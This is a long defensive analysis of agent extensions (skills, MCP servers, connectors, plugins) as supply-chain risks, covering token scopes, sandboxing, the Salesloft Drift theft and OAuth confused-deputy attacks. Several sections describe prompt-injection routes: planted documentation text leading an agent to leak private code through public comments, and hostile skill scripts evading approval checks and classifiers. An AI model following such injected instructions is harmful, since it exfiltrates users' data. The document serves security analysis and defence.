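# AI Agent Extensions as Software Supply-Chain Artifacts: Skills, Connectors, Plugins and MCP Servers

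## The kinds of agent extension and how they are installed

An AI agent extension is a third-party component that a person adds to an AI agent to give it new instructions, new tools or access to an outside service. The four common kinds are skills, Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, connectors and plugins. People find many of them in public catalogues and install them with a single command or a few clicks, much as they would install a browser extension or a software package. The kinds differ in what they contain, where their code runs, and when their text reaches the language model.

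### The agent loop

An agent is a language model running in a loop in which it can call tools, read the results and act again. A tool is a function that the model can request by name, such as one that runs a terminal command or searches the web. The model only produces text, so other software, called the harness, has to carry out the request. The harness also loads extensions and asks the user for approval where its settings require it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses "harness" in the same sense. It describes Claude Code, the company's coding agent, as the layer that supplies the tools and manages what the model sees.

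*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes the cycle in Codex, the company's coding agent. The harness first builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tool definitions and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer to the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer, which may take hundreds of calls.

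The prompt must fit in the model's context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle in one query, and each installed extension takes up some of that room. Harnesses therefore tend to load extensions a piece at a time.

Instructions and data also share this window, since the user's request and any web page the agent fetches both arrive as text. Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. For example, an agent summarising a page might find a sentence telling it to forward the user's mail, and do so. Harnesses label text by its origin, and models give some labels more weight than others, but a model can still act on any text it reads, whatever the label.

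### Skills

A skill is a folder that contains a file of instructions, named SKILL.md, and often some scripts. The folder may also hold reference documents and templates. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the public description of the format, requires the file to open with a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. The description should cover what the skill does and when to use it. All other fields are optional. The format has no version field, but an author can put a version number in the free-form metadata field. An experimental field, allowed-tools, lists tools that the skill may use without asking. The instructions follow these fields as formatted text, with no rules about their form.

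A user can install a skill just by copying its folder into a directory the harness searches. In Claude Code, a skill in the user's personal skills directory is available in every project on that machine.

The agent loads a skill's folder in stages, an arrangement called progressive disclosure. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) illustrates it with a skill for handling PDF files. When a session starts, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the model's standing instructions. This takes up roughly 100 tokens per skill, a token being a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. If the user then asks the agent to fill in a PDF form, the model matches the request to the description and uses a terminal command to read the skill's SKILL.md, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. That file refers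 to a second one, forms.md, which has directions for filling in forms, and the model reads this too. The agent then runs a Python script from the folder to extract all the fields from the PDF, and continues with the form.

At that last stage, the model does not have to read the script. Anthropic presents this as an advantage because the code gives repeatable results and neither the script nor the PDF takes up room in the context window. It also means an agent can run code its model has never read, relying only on the accompanying instructions.

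Prompt injection is somewhat harder to define for skills, because a user installs a skill so that the agent will follow its text. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of skills in public marketplaces, uses the term more broadly, for any instructions in a skill that manipulate the agent into bypassing safety controls or taking unintended actions.

### MCP servers and connectors

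An MCP server is a program that offers tools and data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a shared format for the messages between them. It can run on the same computer as the agent or remotely. In the architecture overview's examples (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a server that provides access to files runs locally, while Sentry's server runs on Sentry's own platform and agents reach it over the web. The harness, which MCP documents call the host, creates one client for each server, and the client handles all messages to and from it. To install a server, the user typically adds an entry to the harness's configuration, with either a command that starts a local program or the address of a remote one.

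Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification of tools, illustrates a complete call with a weather example. The client first sends the server a tools/list request, and the server replies with an entry for each tool it offers. The only entry in this example is get_weather, which has a plain-English description and a schema, a formal statement of the inputs, with a single required field for a city name or zip code. The harness makes this entry available to the model. When the user asks about the weather in New York, the model requests get_weather with the location filled in, and the client passes the request to the server as a tools/call message. The server obtains the weather by whatever means its author chose and returns a line or two of text (72°F, partly cloudy). The harness adds that text to the conversation, and the model uses it to write its answer.

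The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but leaves the design of the approval screen to the harness. It also lets a server change its list of tools and notify clients of the change.

Older accounts of MCP describe an opening handshake in which client and server agree on terms. The revision of 28 July 2026 removed it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of a server can answer it without having received the earlier ones.

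Harnesses differ in how soon they show tool descriptions to the model. In Bolin's example, Codex includes the full definition of a weather tool in the list sent with the first prompt, alongside its own terminal tool. By default, Claude Code shows the model only tool names and each server's general instructions until the model needs a particular tool. Both harnesses add tool results to the context as they arrive. The model normally does not see the server's code, so it relies on the author's description of a tool and on what the tool returns. Users can inspect a local server's files on disk, but they may have no files to inspect for a remote server.

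A connector is a link between an agent and an online account, such as mail or file storage. The user signs in to the account and approves the link, and the service usually issues an access token, a credential sent with later requests. A remote MCP server can provide this link. The protocol's web transport accepts tokens and other credentials, and the project recommends obtaining tokens through OAuth, a standard way for an account holder to grant a program access without giving it a password. One product can therefore be both a connector, the link to the user's account, and an MCP server, the program that answers the calls. Such a connector brings text into the context in the same way as any other MCP server, though the text may be the user's own mail.

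### Plugins

A plugin is an installable bundle that may contain skills, MCP server settings, commands and hooks. Hooks are commands that the harness runs at fixed points, such as after every file edit. Unlike skills and MCP tools, hooks run without the model having to select them.

In its documentation, Anthropic uses a sample plugin, my-plugin, to show how the parts fit together in Claude Code. The plugin's folder contains a manifest, a short file that gives the plugin's name and can add a version and description. It also contains a skill for reviewing code, a file of hooks and a file of MCP settings. Installing the plugin activates all of them. The skill's name and description enter the model's context on every turn, but its full text enters only when the skill is used. The hooks run when their specified events occur, and the MCP server runs during every session in which the plugin is enabled,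 even if the user's task is unrelated to it.

A plugin's MCP settings may point to code outside the bundle. Anthropic's *Plugins reference* gives two sample entries. The first starts a program stored in the plugin's folder. The second uses npx, a tool that can download a package from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code, and run it. Someone reviewing a plugin with the second kind of entry could read every file in it without seeing the server's code.

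### From the publisher to the user

A program's supply chain is everything it draws on or passes through before it runs on a user's machine: its authors, the code they borrowed, the sites that store and list it, and the tools that deliver it. A fault or attack at any of these points can reach users who trust the finished product.

For an agent extension, the chain starts with a publisher, the person or organisation that releases it. The publisher usually keeps the files in a repository, an online store that records each change, often using the version-control system Git. Users find and install extensions from a marketplace, or registry, a public catalogue that need not hold the files itself. A Claude Code marketplace, which Anthropic describes as a catalogue, is a file that lists plugins and where to fetch each one. Claude Code adds Anthropic's official marketplace by default, and users can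 add others, including one a colleague has set up. The catalogues that Liu and colleagues studied, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, gather skills from public repositories and do not require a security review.

Many extensions also have dependencies, which are other software they need to run. The npm package in the plugin example is one, and it may have further dependencies from publishers the user has never heard of. Liu and colleagues' category of supply-chain risk includes dependencies and remote code that could introduce malicious functions after installation.

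A version is a release of a component, which the publisher normally marks with a label such as 1.0. The publisher may be able to attach the same label to different files later. A commit hash is harder to reuse because Git computes this string from a repository's contents and history at one moment, so changing the files produces a different hash. Pinning means fixing an installed component to one exact version, usually by its commit hash. Without a pin, an installer may fetch whatever the repository contains at the time of installation.

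### Growth of the formats and their marketplaces

OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT in 2023. They let the chatbot call outside services, which made them more like MCP servers than like the bundles now called plugins. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, partly so that developers would not have to write a separate integration for each pairing of AI product and data source, and OpenAI adopted it in March 2025. Claude Code added skills in October 2025. Liu and colleagues date the open standard for skills to the same month, but Anthropic's announcement of the standard is dated 18 December 2025. Codex and Google's Gemini CLI also support skills.

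The marketplaces filled quickly. In December 2025, about two months after the launch, Liu and colleagues collected 42,447 skills, 27,365 from skills.rest and 15,082 from skillsmp.com. They removed 7,353 that pointed to repositories that no longer existed, along with duplicates, non-English skills and skills with fewer than ten lines of instructions, which left 31,132. For *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) later crawled major public marketplaces and gathered 110,046 skills, of which they kept 68,312 after discarding duplicates and unavailable bundles.

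The later total is about 2.6 times the earlier one before filtering and 2.2 times after it. These ratios can't be used as growth rates, because crawls differ in which marketplaces they cover and how much of each one they reach, and Liu and colleagues filtered more strictly. Still, the number of listings has fairly clearly grown. Listing counts are little help in estimating how many people installed anything. The MCP maintainers' July 2026 figure of close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main software development kits has a similar weakness, since automated systems can download the same kit many times.

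The table sets out the four kinds as they usually appear, with the connector in its form as a remote MCP server.

| Kind | Contents | Place of execution | Source of access | Method of update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | SKILL.md instructions, often with scripts and reference files | The model follows the instructions; scripts run where the agent runs commands | The agent's session and its tools | The user or an installer replaces the folder |
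| MCP server | A program that offers tools, data and prompt templates | The user's machine if local, the operator's platform if remote | The user account that runs a local server; the operator's systems and any credentials the client sends to a remote one | The user or a package tool fetches a new release of a local server; the operator changes a remote one |
| Connector | A link to an online account, with little or nothing to install locally | The service's or operator's platform | An access token that the user approves | The operator changes the service |
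| Plugin | A bundle of skills, MCP server settings, commands and hooks | Local parts run on the user's machine; the settings may point to remote servers | The user's own privileges for local code, plus the access of each bundled server | The harness fetches a new release through the marketplace |

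## How an installed extension gains the user's authority

Installing an extension usually changes who can direct how an agent's session uses its existing access, without adding to that access. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a study of 6,309 marketplace skills, distinguishes privilege from authority. Privilege is what the session may do, such as open a file, run a command or use a stored password, and authority is the standing to direct how that privilege is used. A new skill adds no privilege, but it gives its author authority because the agent treats the skill's text as instructions whenever it loads the skill, and the user does not have to confirm this each time. A connector also adds privilege, since it brings an access token for an account the session could not reach before.

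Older security writing defines "permission" and "authority" differently. In *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003), permission is a direct right to act on something, and authority covers every effect a program can cause, including through other programs. In the paper's example, the program Bob has no right to open a password file, but another program, Alice, can open it and sends Bob copies of the text. Bob therefore has authority to read the file without having permission. A skill's author is in much the same position as Bob, and the agent is in Alice's. Under either definition, a list of what a skill may access by itself is a poor guide to what can happen through it.

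### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

An extension can easily use the session's privileges because common operating systems attach access to the user's account, not to each program. In *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), Miller, Yee and Shapiro call this ambient authority, defined as authority "exercised, but not selected, by its user". Here "authority" means the ability to use a resource. They compare ambient authority to a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone entitled to pass.

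On Unix, a program asks for a file by name and presents no credential. The system decides whether to open the file by checking the account the program runs under, so two programs started by the same person can normally open the same files, whatever each program is for. Miller and Shapiro give the example of Solitaire, which needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a game, but could also search the player's email without breaking any of the system's rules.

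Ambient authority causes trouble for honest programs too. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of a compiler there could choose which file received its debugging output. Tymshare's programmers had also given the compiler a licence to write to files in a system directory called SYSX, so that it could record which language features people used in a statistics file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. A user who had learned the name of the billing file supplied it as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

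Hardy finds problems with each of the obvious fixes. The compiler could block debugging output to SYSX, but some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could block the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and programmers would have to revise the compiler whenever someone added one. He traces the fault to the compiler having two sources of access. It had the user's access for writing the user's output and its own licence for writing statistics, but it could not specify which it was using when it asked to open a file. A program in this position is a deputy, and it becomes a confused deputy when someone gets it to use its own legitimate authority for a party who lacks that authority.

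Tymshare first added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a resource and also carry the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability to give the compiler for that file. Miller and colleagues caution that a program can still become a confused deputy if it holds separate permissions but tries all of them on every resource.

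An agent faces a harder version of the problem Hardy's compiler had. The compiler received the user's file name as a separate input, but an agent receives requests as prose, in the same context as web pages, tool results and the text of its extensions. If a skill's instructions lead the agent to read a private file for the skill's author, the agent is a confused deputy. If the skill contains a script that reads the file itself, the script is doing what its author wrote it to do. Hardy calls this the Trojan horse problem, in which a program gets the access of the person who runs it. A model that is better at recognizing malicious instructions may be less easily confused, but it can do little about a hostile script that is already running.

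### The argument from installation to access

The case for treating installation as a grant of the user's access has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The extension steers the agent, or runs code beside it.
2. The agent's session holds the user's files, credentials and network access.
3. No boundary separates the extension from the rest of the session.
4. **Therefore:** installing the extension makes that access available to its author.

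The user's authority can be available to an extension without being used, and the argument applies equally to extensions whose authors mean no harm. The author is not present in the session and can act only through text or code written in advance. That is enough to delete a file, but stealing one also requires a way to send it out, so network access matters more than its place in the list suggests.

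Whether a session has the user's access depends on where it runs. A coding agent on a developer's laptop normally runs under the developer's account, with that account's access to files and the network. A cloud session can give an extension much less access. Anthropic, for example, runs its hosted Claude Code sessions in isolated virtual machines with limited network access and keeps the user's actual GitHub token outside the machine, behind a proxy.

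The best direct evidence on boundaries comes from a different class of agent. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined OpenClaw and three similar agents. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own system and can work with files, mail and calendars. All four agents put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context, whereas an operating system isolates each program's memory from that of other programs. They also enforced file-access rules at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text, so no more privileged layer could enforce the rules if that code failed.

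Pirch and colleagues left out coding agents because those agents run in more tightly controlled environments, so the findings on file access may not apply to Claude Code or Codex. But coding agents also place skill text and tool results in one shared context. As Miller and colleagues explain, common systems track access by account, so by default they also treat one extension's script and another extension's server as the same party if both run under the user's account.

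### Skills that contain only instructions

A skill with only instructions is the weakest case for the argument. It has no code of its own, so it can act only through tool calls, which the harness can check. An author who writes a harmful instruction also can't be sure that the agent will carry it out. Pirch and colleagues point out that the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text.

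The model may also recognise the instruction as harmful and refuse. The closest available figures are for prompt injection in fetched material. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 scenarios run ten times each. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft or financial fraud. Attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed, and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Full Access mode. Because Anthropic commissioned the test and its own models did best, I would want an independent repeat before relying on the ranking.

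These figures probably overstate how well refusal protects against a malicious skill. The attacks in the test arrived in material the agent had fetched, whereas a skill's text arrives as instructions the user chose to install. A request to send a copy of every note to a backup address could look like part of the skill's job. Refusal may greatly limit an extension's control over the agent when the instruction is blatant and the model is resistant, but it does so much less when the instruction fits the skill's stated purpose.

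A skill may still run code even if its folder contains no script files. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* lists two ways this can happen: the skill's text can include a command that runs as soon as the skill loads, and the skill can set up hooks that run around every tool use. A reader has to check the SKILL.md file for both before treating the skill as only instructions.

### Skills with scripts

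When a skill includes a script, its instructions only need to get the agent to run it. The harness can approve or block the terminal command that starts the script, but its permission rules do not control what the script does afterwards. A University of Vermont guide to Claude Code explains that these rules operate inside the Claude Code process, before a tool runs. Once the script starts, it has the same access as the user's account unless something else confines it. The model can run the script without reading it, so it may have to decide whether to refuse based only on a file name and a sentence of description.

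The user may have to approve the command first. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the harness asks before running commands that can modify the system. Anthropic measured how well these prompts protect users in a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own machines or projects, though users are also known to become habituated to prompts.

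Claude Code no longer relies on such prompts by default. According to Anthropic, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan start in auto mode from version 2.1.283. In this mode a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) in the tester study. In a separate exercise with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, it still missed 7% of synthetic attacks after Anthropic strengthened it. Codex has a comparable mode called Auto-review, in which 5.83% of the Trajectory Labs attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol.

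In the tester study, both the humans and the classifier were tested on commands whose danger was visible in the text. A command that runs a formatting script looks the same whether or not the script is harmful, so they could catch a harmful script considerably less often. A skill's allowed-tools field can also reduce the number of approval prompts, and Pandey and colleagues note that in at least one major agent, tools that are not on the list can still be called.

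Approval by a person or a classifier therefore weakens the claim that the extension can steer the agent into acting. It doesn't affect the other two premises, because an approved script has the same access as an unchecked one.

### Local MCP servers and plugins with hooks

A local MCP server can use the user's access without steering the agent. The harness starts it as a separate process under the user's account, and it can open files or connect to the internet without receiving a tool call. The harness's view is limited to the messages between its client and the server. If the user refuses every call to the server's tools, the model gets nothing from the server, but the process keeps running with the same access.

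The user's main safeguard is therefore the decision to trust the server. Claude Code prompts the user to make this decision for each new server, except in non-interactive runs, where the check is off. Anthropic reviews connectors against its listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but says it does not security-audit any MCP server.

Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a sandbox built into Claude Code that uses the operating system to restrict what a process can reach. The user has to turn it on, and it applies only to commands that the agent runs through its terminal tool, Bash, and to the processes those commands start. The harness itself starts a local MCP server, so on this description the server runs outside the sandbox. Confining the server would mean isolating all of Claude Code, for instance in a container or virtual machine.

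A skill's script runs through the terminal tool, so the sandbox can keep it from using the session's full access. By default, the script can write only to the working directory and needs approval to reach each new internet domain. It can still read nearly the whole computer, including the usual locations of login keys and cloud credentials, so the default sandbox is much better at preventing damage outside the working directory than at keeping secrets from the script.

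Plugins with hooks support the argument about as strongly as local servers do. The model does not select hooks, so it cannot refuse them. According to ramimac.me, a hook can run a command before or after every tool use, or send data to an outside server each time. Plugins can also add servers, so Anthropic warns that a project's own MCP settings file does not show every server a session can load.

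For local servers and hooks, then, access follows almost directly from installation once the session starts, unless the user has isolated the whole session.

### A note-formatting skill on a developer's laptop

Suppose a developer keeps meeting notes in a folder of text files and starts Claude Code there. She installs a skill that tidies headings and lists. Its SKILL.md file tells the agent to run a bundled Python script on whichever note she names. Her laptop also holds private source code in another folder, keys for logging in to remote machines, a file of cloud credentials, and a service password in an environment variable, which programs inherit when they start. *Agent Skills Threat Model*, from the software security company SafeDep, describes a similar skill, which formats code files, and notes that its script runs "with full agent permissions".

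The script needs only enough of this authority to read one note and write the result back. It doesn't need the network or any other file. Miller and Shapiro show how a system could grant just that much by comparing two Unix commands that copy a file. The first, cp, receives two file names and opens the files itself, so it needs access to any file the user might name. In the second, the user's shell opens both files and passes the open files to cat, which needs no other access. The script in this example works like cp, but a harness could instead pass it the note's text and save the output, as the shell does with cat.

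The table compares what the script needs with what it could reach once it runs. The sandbox column assumes the default file and network rules.

| Resource | Needed | Default: auto mode, no sandbox | Manual mode, no sandbox | Sandbox on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check before the script starts | n/a | Classifier can review the command | User approves the command | None in auto-allow mode; otherwise the usual check |
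| The named note | Read and write | Read and write | Read and write | Read and write |
| Other notes in the folder | None | Read and write | Read and write | Read and write |
| Private code in another folder | None | Read and write | Read and write | Read |
| Login keys and cloud credentials | None | Read and write | Read and write | Read |
| Password in an environment variable | None | Read | Read | Read |
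| Internet | None | Any address the laptop can reach | Any address the laptop can reach | Domains the user approves |

Auto mode and Manual mode both control whether the command runs, but neither limits what the script does afterwards.

The sandbox limits where a script can write and what it can reach on the network, but data can still get out. A malicious script could copy a login key into the notes folder, and an ordinary backup might then send the key off the machine. The developer might also have approved a broad domain such as github.com for other work, and Anthropic warns that data can be stolen through such domains. She can tighten the settings so that sandboxed commands cannot read her home directory outside the project or inherit cloud credentials. She should also confirm that the sandbox is running, because if it cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and continues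 without it.

If the skill had only instructions, each step would need its own tool call, and the choice of mode would matter more. In auto mode, Claude Code's built-in file tools can read outside the working folder without the developer's approval. In Manual mode they need her approval, but Anthropic notes that read-only terminal commands, which run without a prompt, have broader read access. The instructions might therefore bring a private file into the model's context without a prompt in either mode. Sending the file to an outside address would take another call. She would normally see a prompt for that call in Manual mode, while in auto mode it would normally go to the classifier.

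If the author instead released the formatter as a local MCP server, the developer would approve it once, as a new server. It would then start with her sessions, even if she formatted no notes, and would have the access shown in the default column even with the Bash sandbox turned on.

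## Connectors, access tokens and combined access

A connector reaches an online account, so the laptop's file permissions do little to restrict it. Its access token determines what it can do, and the service checks that token on each request. The token can allow much less than the user's own login, depending on which permissions the service offers and which of them the connector requests.

### How a connector gets a token

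Most connectors obtain their tokens through OAuth. Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that a typical MCP deployment may cross several systems and organisations. Besides the client and the MCP server, it includes an authorisation server, which asks for the user's consent, issues tokens, and may belong to another company.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) gives the sequence for remote servers, which in outline is:

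1. The client sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it and tells the client how to find the authorisation server, ideally naming the scope it needs.
2. The client opens the authorisation server's page in the user's browser, and the user approves the request.
3. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the client with an authorisation code, a temporary string that stands for the user's approval.
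4. The client exchanges the code for an access token and sometimes a refresh token.
5. The client includes the access token in every later request, and the MCP server checks it before answering.

The code travels through the browser, where another program might intercept it. A technique called PKCE makes an intercepted code useless without a secret that the client generates at the start. The client sends a scrambled form of the secret with the first request and reveals the secret itself only when it redeems the code.

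The access token normally has no such protection, so anyone with a copy can use it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that a thief's requests will look legitimate to the service, and recommends that access tokens expire quickly. When one expires, the client can use the refresh token to get another without asking the user again, so a connector may keep its access long after the user has forgotten about it. For clients that cannot store a secret securely, such as many desktop apps, the authorisation server must replace the refresh token as the client uses it, which makes an old copy less useful.

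This does not apply to every extension. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and under the specification, local servers that communicate directly with the harness should take their credentials from the environment instead. Such a server might hold a password or key obtained without a consent screen.

A token's scope specifies which data and operations it permits. If the MCP server names a scope when it refuses the client's first request, the client should request that scope. Otherwise, the client should request every scope on the server's published list. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* defends this fallback by arguing that a general-purpose client rarely has enough information about a service to choose, so the authorisation server and the user can decide instead. But the same guidance lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. It describes an attacker stealing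 a token that is broad only because the server listed every scope and the client requested them all. The fallback's safety therefore depends largely on the server author keeping the list short, unless the user is willing and able to refuse some of the scopes.

Scopes also accumulate. When an operation needs more access than the token allows, the client should request a new token that covers both the scopes it requested before and the ones it now lacks. This preserves the access that other operations need, but it also means a connector can keep write access after the one task that required it is finished.

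### A mail connector that only needs to read

Suppose a user connects Gmail to an agent and asks it only to summarise her unread messages each morning. The table compares five of Google's Gmail scopes.

| Gmail scope | Read message text | Send mail | Move mail to trash | Delete permanently, bypassing trash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gmail.metadata | No, labels and headers only | No | No | No |
| gmail.readonly | Yes | No | No | No |
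| gmail.send | No | Yes | No | No |
| gmail.modify | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| mail.google.com | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The narrowest scope in the table that suits her task is gmail.readonly, which lets the agent read all her messages and settings when it needs only the unread mail. Google's list has no scope for one sender, label or date range. It does have a reading scope for Gmail add-ons that applies only while the add-on is running, but that is little use to an agent working outside Gmail. The author of a mail connector therefore can't remove this part of the excess access by choosing a narrower scope.

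The connector's author decides whether to ask for more than gmail.readonly. xAI's Gmail connector for its chatbot Grok starts with that scope and requests gmail.modify or gmail.send only when an organisation's administrators enable tools that need them. OpenAI's help page lists gmail.modify for ChatGPT. As Notebookcheck points out, Google's description of that scope excludes only immediate permanent deletion. OpenAI ties the scopes ChatGPT requests to the actions administrators enable, so the wider scope is presumably for people who also want the agent to write or organise mail. If a user who only wants summaries grants it, the agent can also send mail in her name and put her messages in the trash.

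She may not be able to refuse the extra access and still use the connector. In *How to set Gmail OAuth for ONLY READ?*, a thread on the user forum of the automation tool n8n, someone who wanted read-only access got an error unless they granted full permission. Another user explained that n8n's built-in Gmail credential adds gmail.modify and gmail.compose automatically, and the suggested fix was a custom credential. One forum thread is poor evidence of how common this is, but it shows that a service can offer a narrow scope that is still hard for a user to get.

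The harness may offer its own controls over what the agent does with the account. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, such settings govern how ChatGPT uses an app once it has access, and do not change what the provider has granted. If the user blocks sending in these settings, ChatGPT should stop sending mail, but a thief with a copy of a gmail.modify token could still send it. Google enforces the token's scope regardless of what the model does or who holds the token.

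The difference also matters when a connector gains features. In July 2026, Anthropic's documentation described Claude's Gmail connector as only able to read and search mail. By August, an update let it send, reply to and forward messages, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails*. An existing user of a connector like this would have to consent again before it could send anything if its token were limited to gmail.readonly, but not if the token had the gmail.modify scope, which already allows sending.

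Anthropic says that Claude mirrors the user's existing permissions in Google Workspace, so it can't open files that the user couldn't open. This does little to limit the connector to the access it needs to write a summary.

### Who holds the token

A remote connector may depend on two tokens held by different parties. The harness has a token for the MCP server. If that server fetches mail from Gmail, it also needs a token that Gmail accepts, which the server's operator usually stores. A breach at either the harness provider or the server's operator could expose the user's account, even though she may think of the connector as a single link between the agent and her mail.

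The Model Context Protocol forbids token passthrough, in which a server forwards the token it received from the harness instead of holding a second one. The client must specify which server it wants a token for, and each server must reject tokens meant for any other. Without that check, someone who obtained a token from one service could try it at the others. Forwarding may also cause the mail service's logs to attribute a request to the wrong party. The rule limits where a stolen token can be used, provided the authorisation server supports tying tokens to their destinations. But it can't protect the separate Gmail token from someone who breaks into the operator's systems.

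A server that holds access for many users can also become a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Model Context Protocol describes how this could happen to a proxy server that connects many clients to an outside service but uses a single fixed identity with that service. When a user first approves the proxy, the outside service may leave a cookie in her browser to remember her consent. An attacker then registers their own client with the proxy, giving a return address they control, and sends her a link. If she follows it, the outside service recognises the proxy and the cookie, and skips its consent screen. The proxy completes the process and sends its own authorisation code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and can act as her.

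The proxy wrongly treats her consent to it as consent to any client that uses it. To prevent this, the proxy must get her approval for each new client before it contacts the outside service. Its consent page must name the client, list the requested scopes and show the return address. The attack also requires a proxy that lets unknown clients register themselves. The July 2026 specification deprecates the usual method for this, dynamic client registration, but keeps it for older systems.

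Some extensions keep tokens on the user's machine. GWS Connector (2026), a local plugin for Google Workspace, stores them in the operating system's keychain and communicates directly with Google, so there is no central store of customers' tokens to steal. It still requests gmail.modify and access to the user's calendar and Drive files. The tokens are also on the same computer as any other extension that runs under the user's account, so local storage avoids the risk of a breach at the operator but depends more on the security of the user's computer.

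### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025 an intruder used stolen tokens to take data from many companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft. Customers had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept records of their clients. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's account of the attack (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the activity from as early as 8 August to at least 18 August.

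The intruder used the tokens to query Salesforce for customer accounts, sales opportunities, user details and support cases, and to export large volumes of this data. The intruder then searched the exported data for passwords and for keys to other services, including Amazon's cloud and the data platform Snowflake. Google's investigators judged that the intruder's main aim was to collect such credentials. A company that had pasted a cloud key into a support case might therefore have exposed systems it had never connected to Drift.

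On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

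They don't say how many organisations the theft affected. Google's threat intelligence group told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially impacted organisations. That is probably the number exposed, since the group didn't say that each had lost data.

A client alert from the law firm McDermott, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, adds that Salesloft confirmed intruders had been in its development platform between March and June 2025. If they copied the tokens in that period, the tokens still worked more than a month later. Short-lived access tokens would have been a limited defence because the thieves also had refresh tokens.

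The Drift theft is a close precedent for connectors because an outside company held many customers' tokens and they were stolen. Drift was not an MCP server, though, and nothing in Google's account involves prompt injection or a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Scope and configuration limited some of the damage. The Drift Email tokens gave access only to the mail accounts in an organisation that had been set up to work with Drift. Narrower Salesforce scopes might have reduced what each customer lost, but not the number of customers whose tokens were in one place.

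### How modest extensions combine

Unlike the intruder in the Drift case, who had to steal tokens, an attacker who can supply text that an agent reads may not need to steal any, because the agent's session already has access to the accounts and can move data between them.

When a user enables several extensions in one session, the agent gets their combined access. If one extension can read mail and another can post to a website, the agent can post the mail to the website, which neither extension could do alone. The results of both extensions enter the same context, and each service receives only a valid token and an ordinary request.

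An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. The attacker puts an instruction in the untrusted content, and the agent follows it, collecting the private data and sending it to the attacker. Security writers often call this combination of capabilities the lethal trifecta.

A developer might use an agent with three extensions: a mail connector with read-only access, a web tool that fetches pages from any address, and a code-repository connector that can read her private projects and post comments on public ones.

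| Extension | Private data | Untrusted content | Outbound channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, read-only | Her messages | Mail from strangers | None |
| Web tool | None | Any page it fetches | Text placed in the address it requests |
| Code repository | Her private code | Comments and files from strangers | Public comments |

She asks the agent to look up how a software library works and update her project. The documentation page contains text that an attacker has disguised as setup instructions. It leads the agent to read a private file and quote it in a public comment, where the attacker reads it. No one stole a token, and every request stayed within the scope she had approved.

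Two of her extensions hold private data, all three can bring in untrusted content and two can send data out, which makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 possible routes. The code connector provides one of these by itself. The other 11 need at least two extensions, so a reviewer who examined each extension separately would miss them. If the mail connector had gmail.modify instead of read-only access, it could also send data out, and the total would rise to 18. If the code connector could only read, the total would fall from 12 to 6. Removing the web tool as well would bring it to zero, because neither remaining extension could send data out.

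These route counts don't measure how likely an attack is. The model might ignore the planted text, or the developer might reject the comment when the harness prompts her for approval. A route that uses the web tool may be harder for her to notice, since fetching a page looks like reading.

*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a list of 38 threats to systems that use MCP, describes a case from early 2025 similar to the code example. Someone placed malicious files in public GitHub repositories. When a developer's assistant read one, the file redirected it to a second tool, which sent out data from private repositories. The list accepts both laboratory demonstrations and real attacks as evidence, so the case's inclusion does not show how often this happens.

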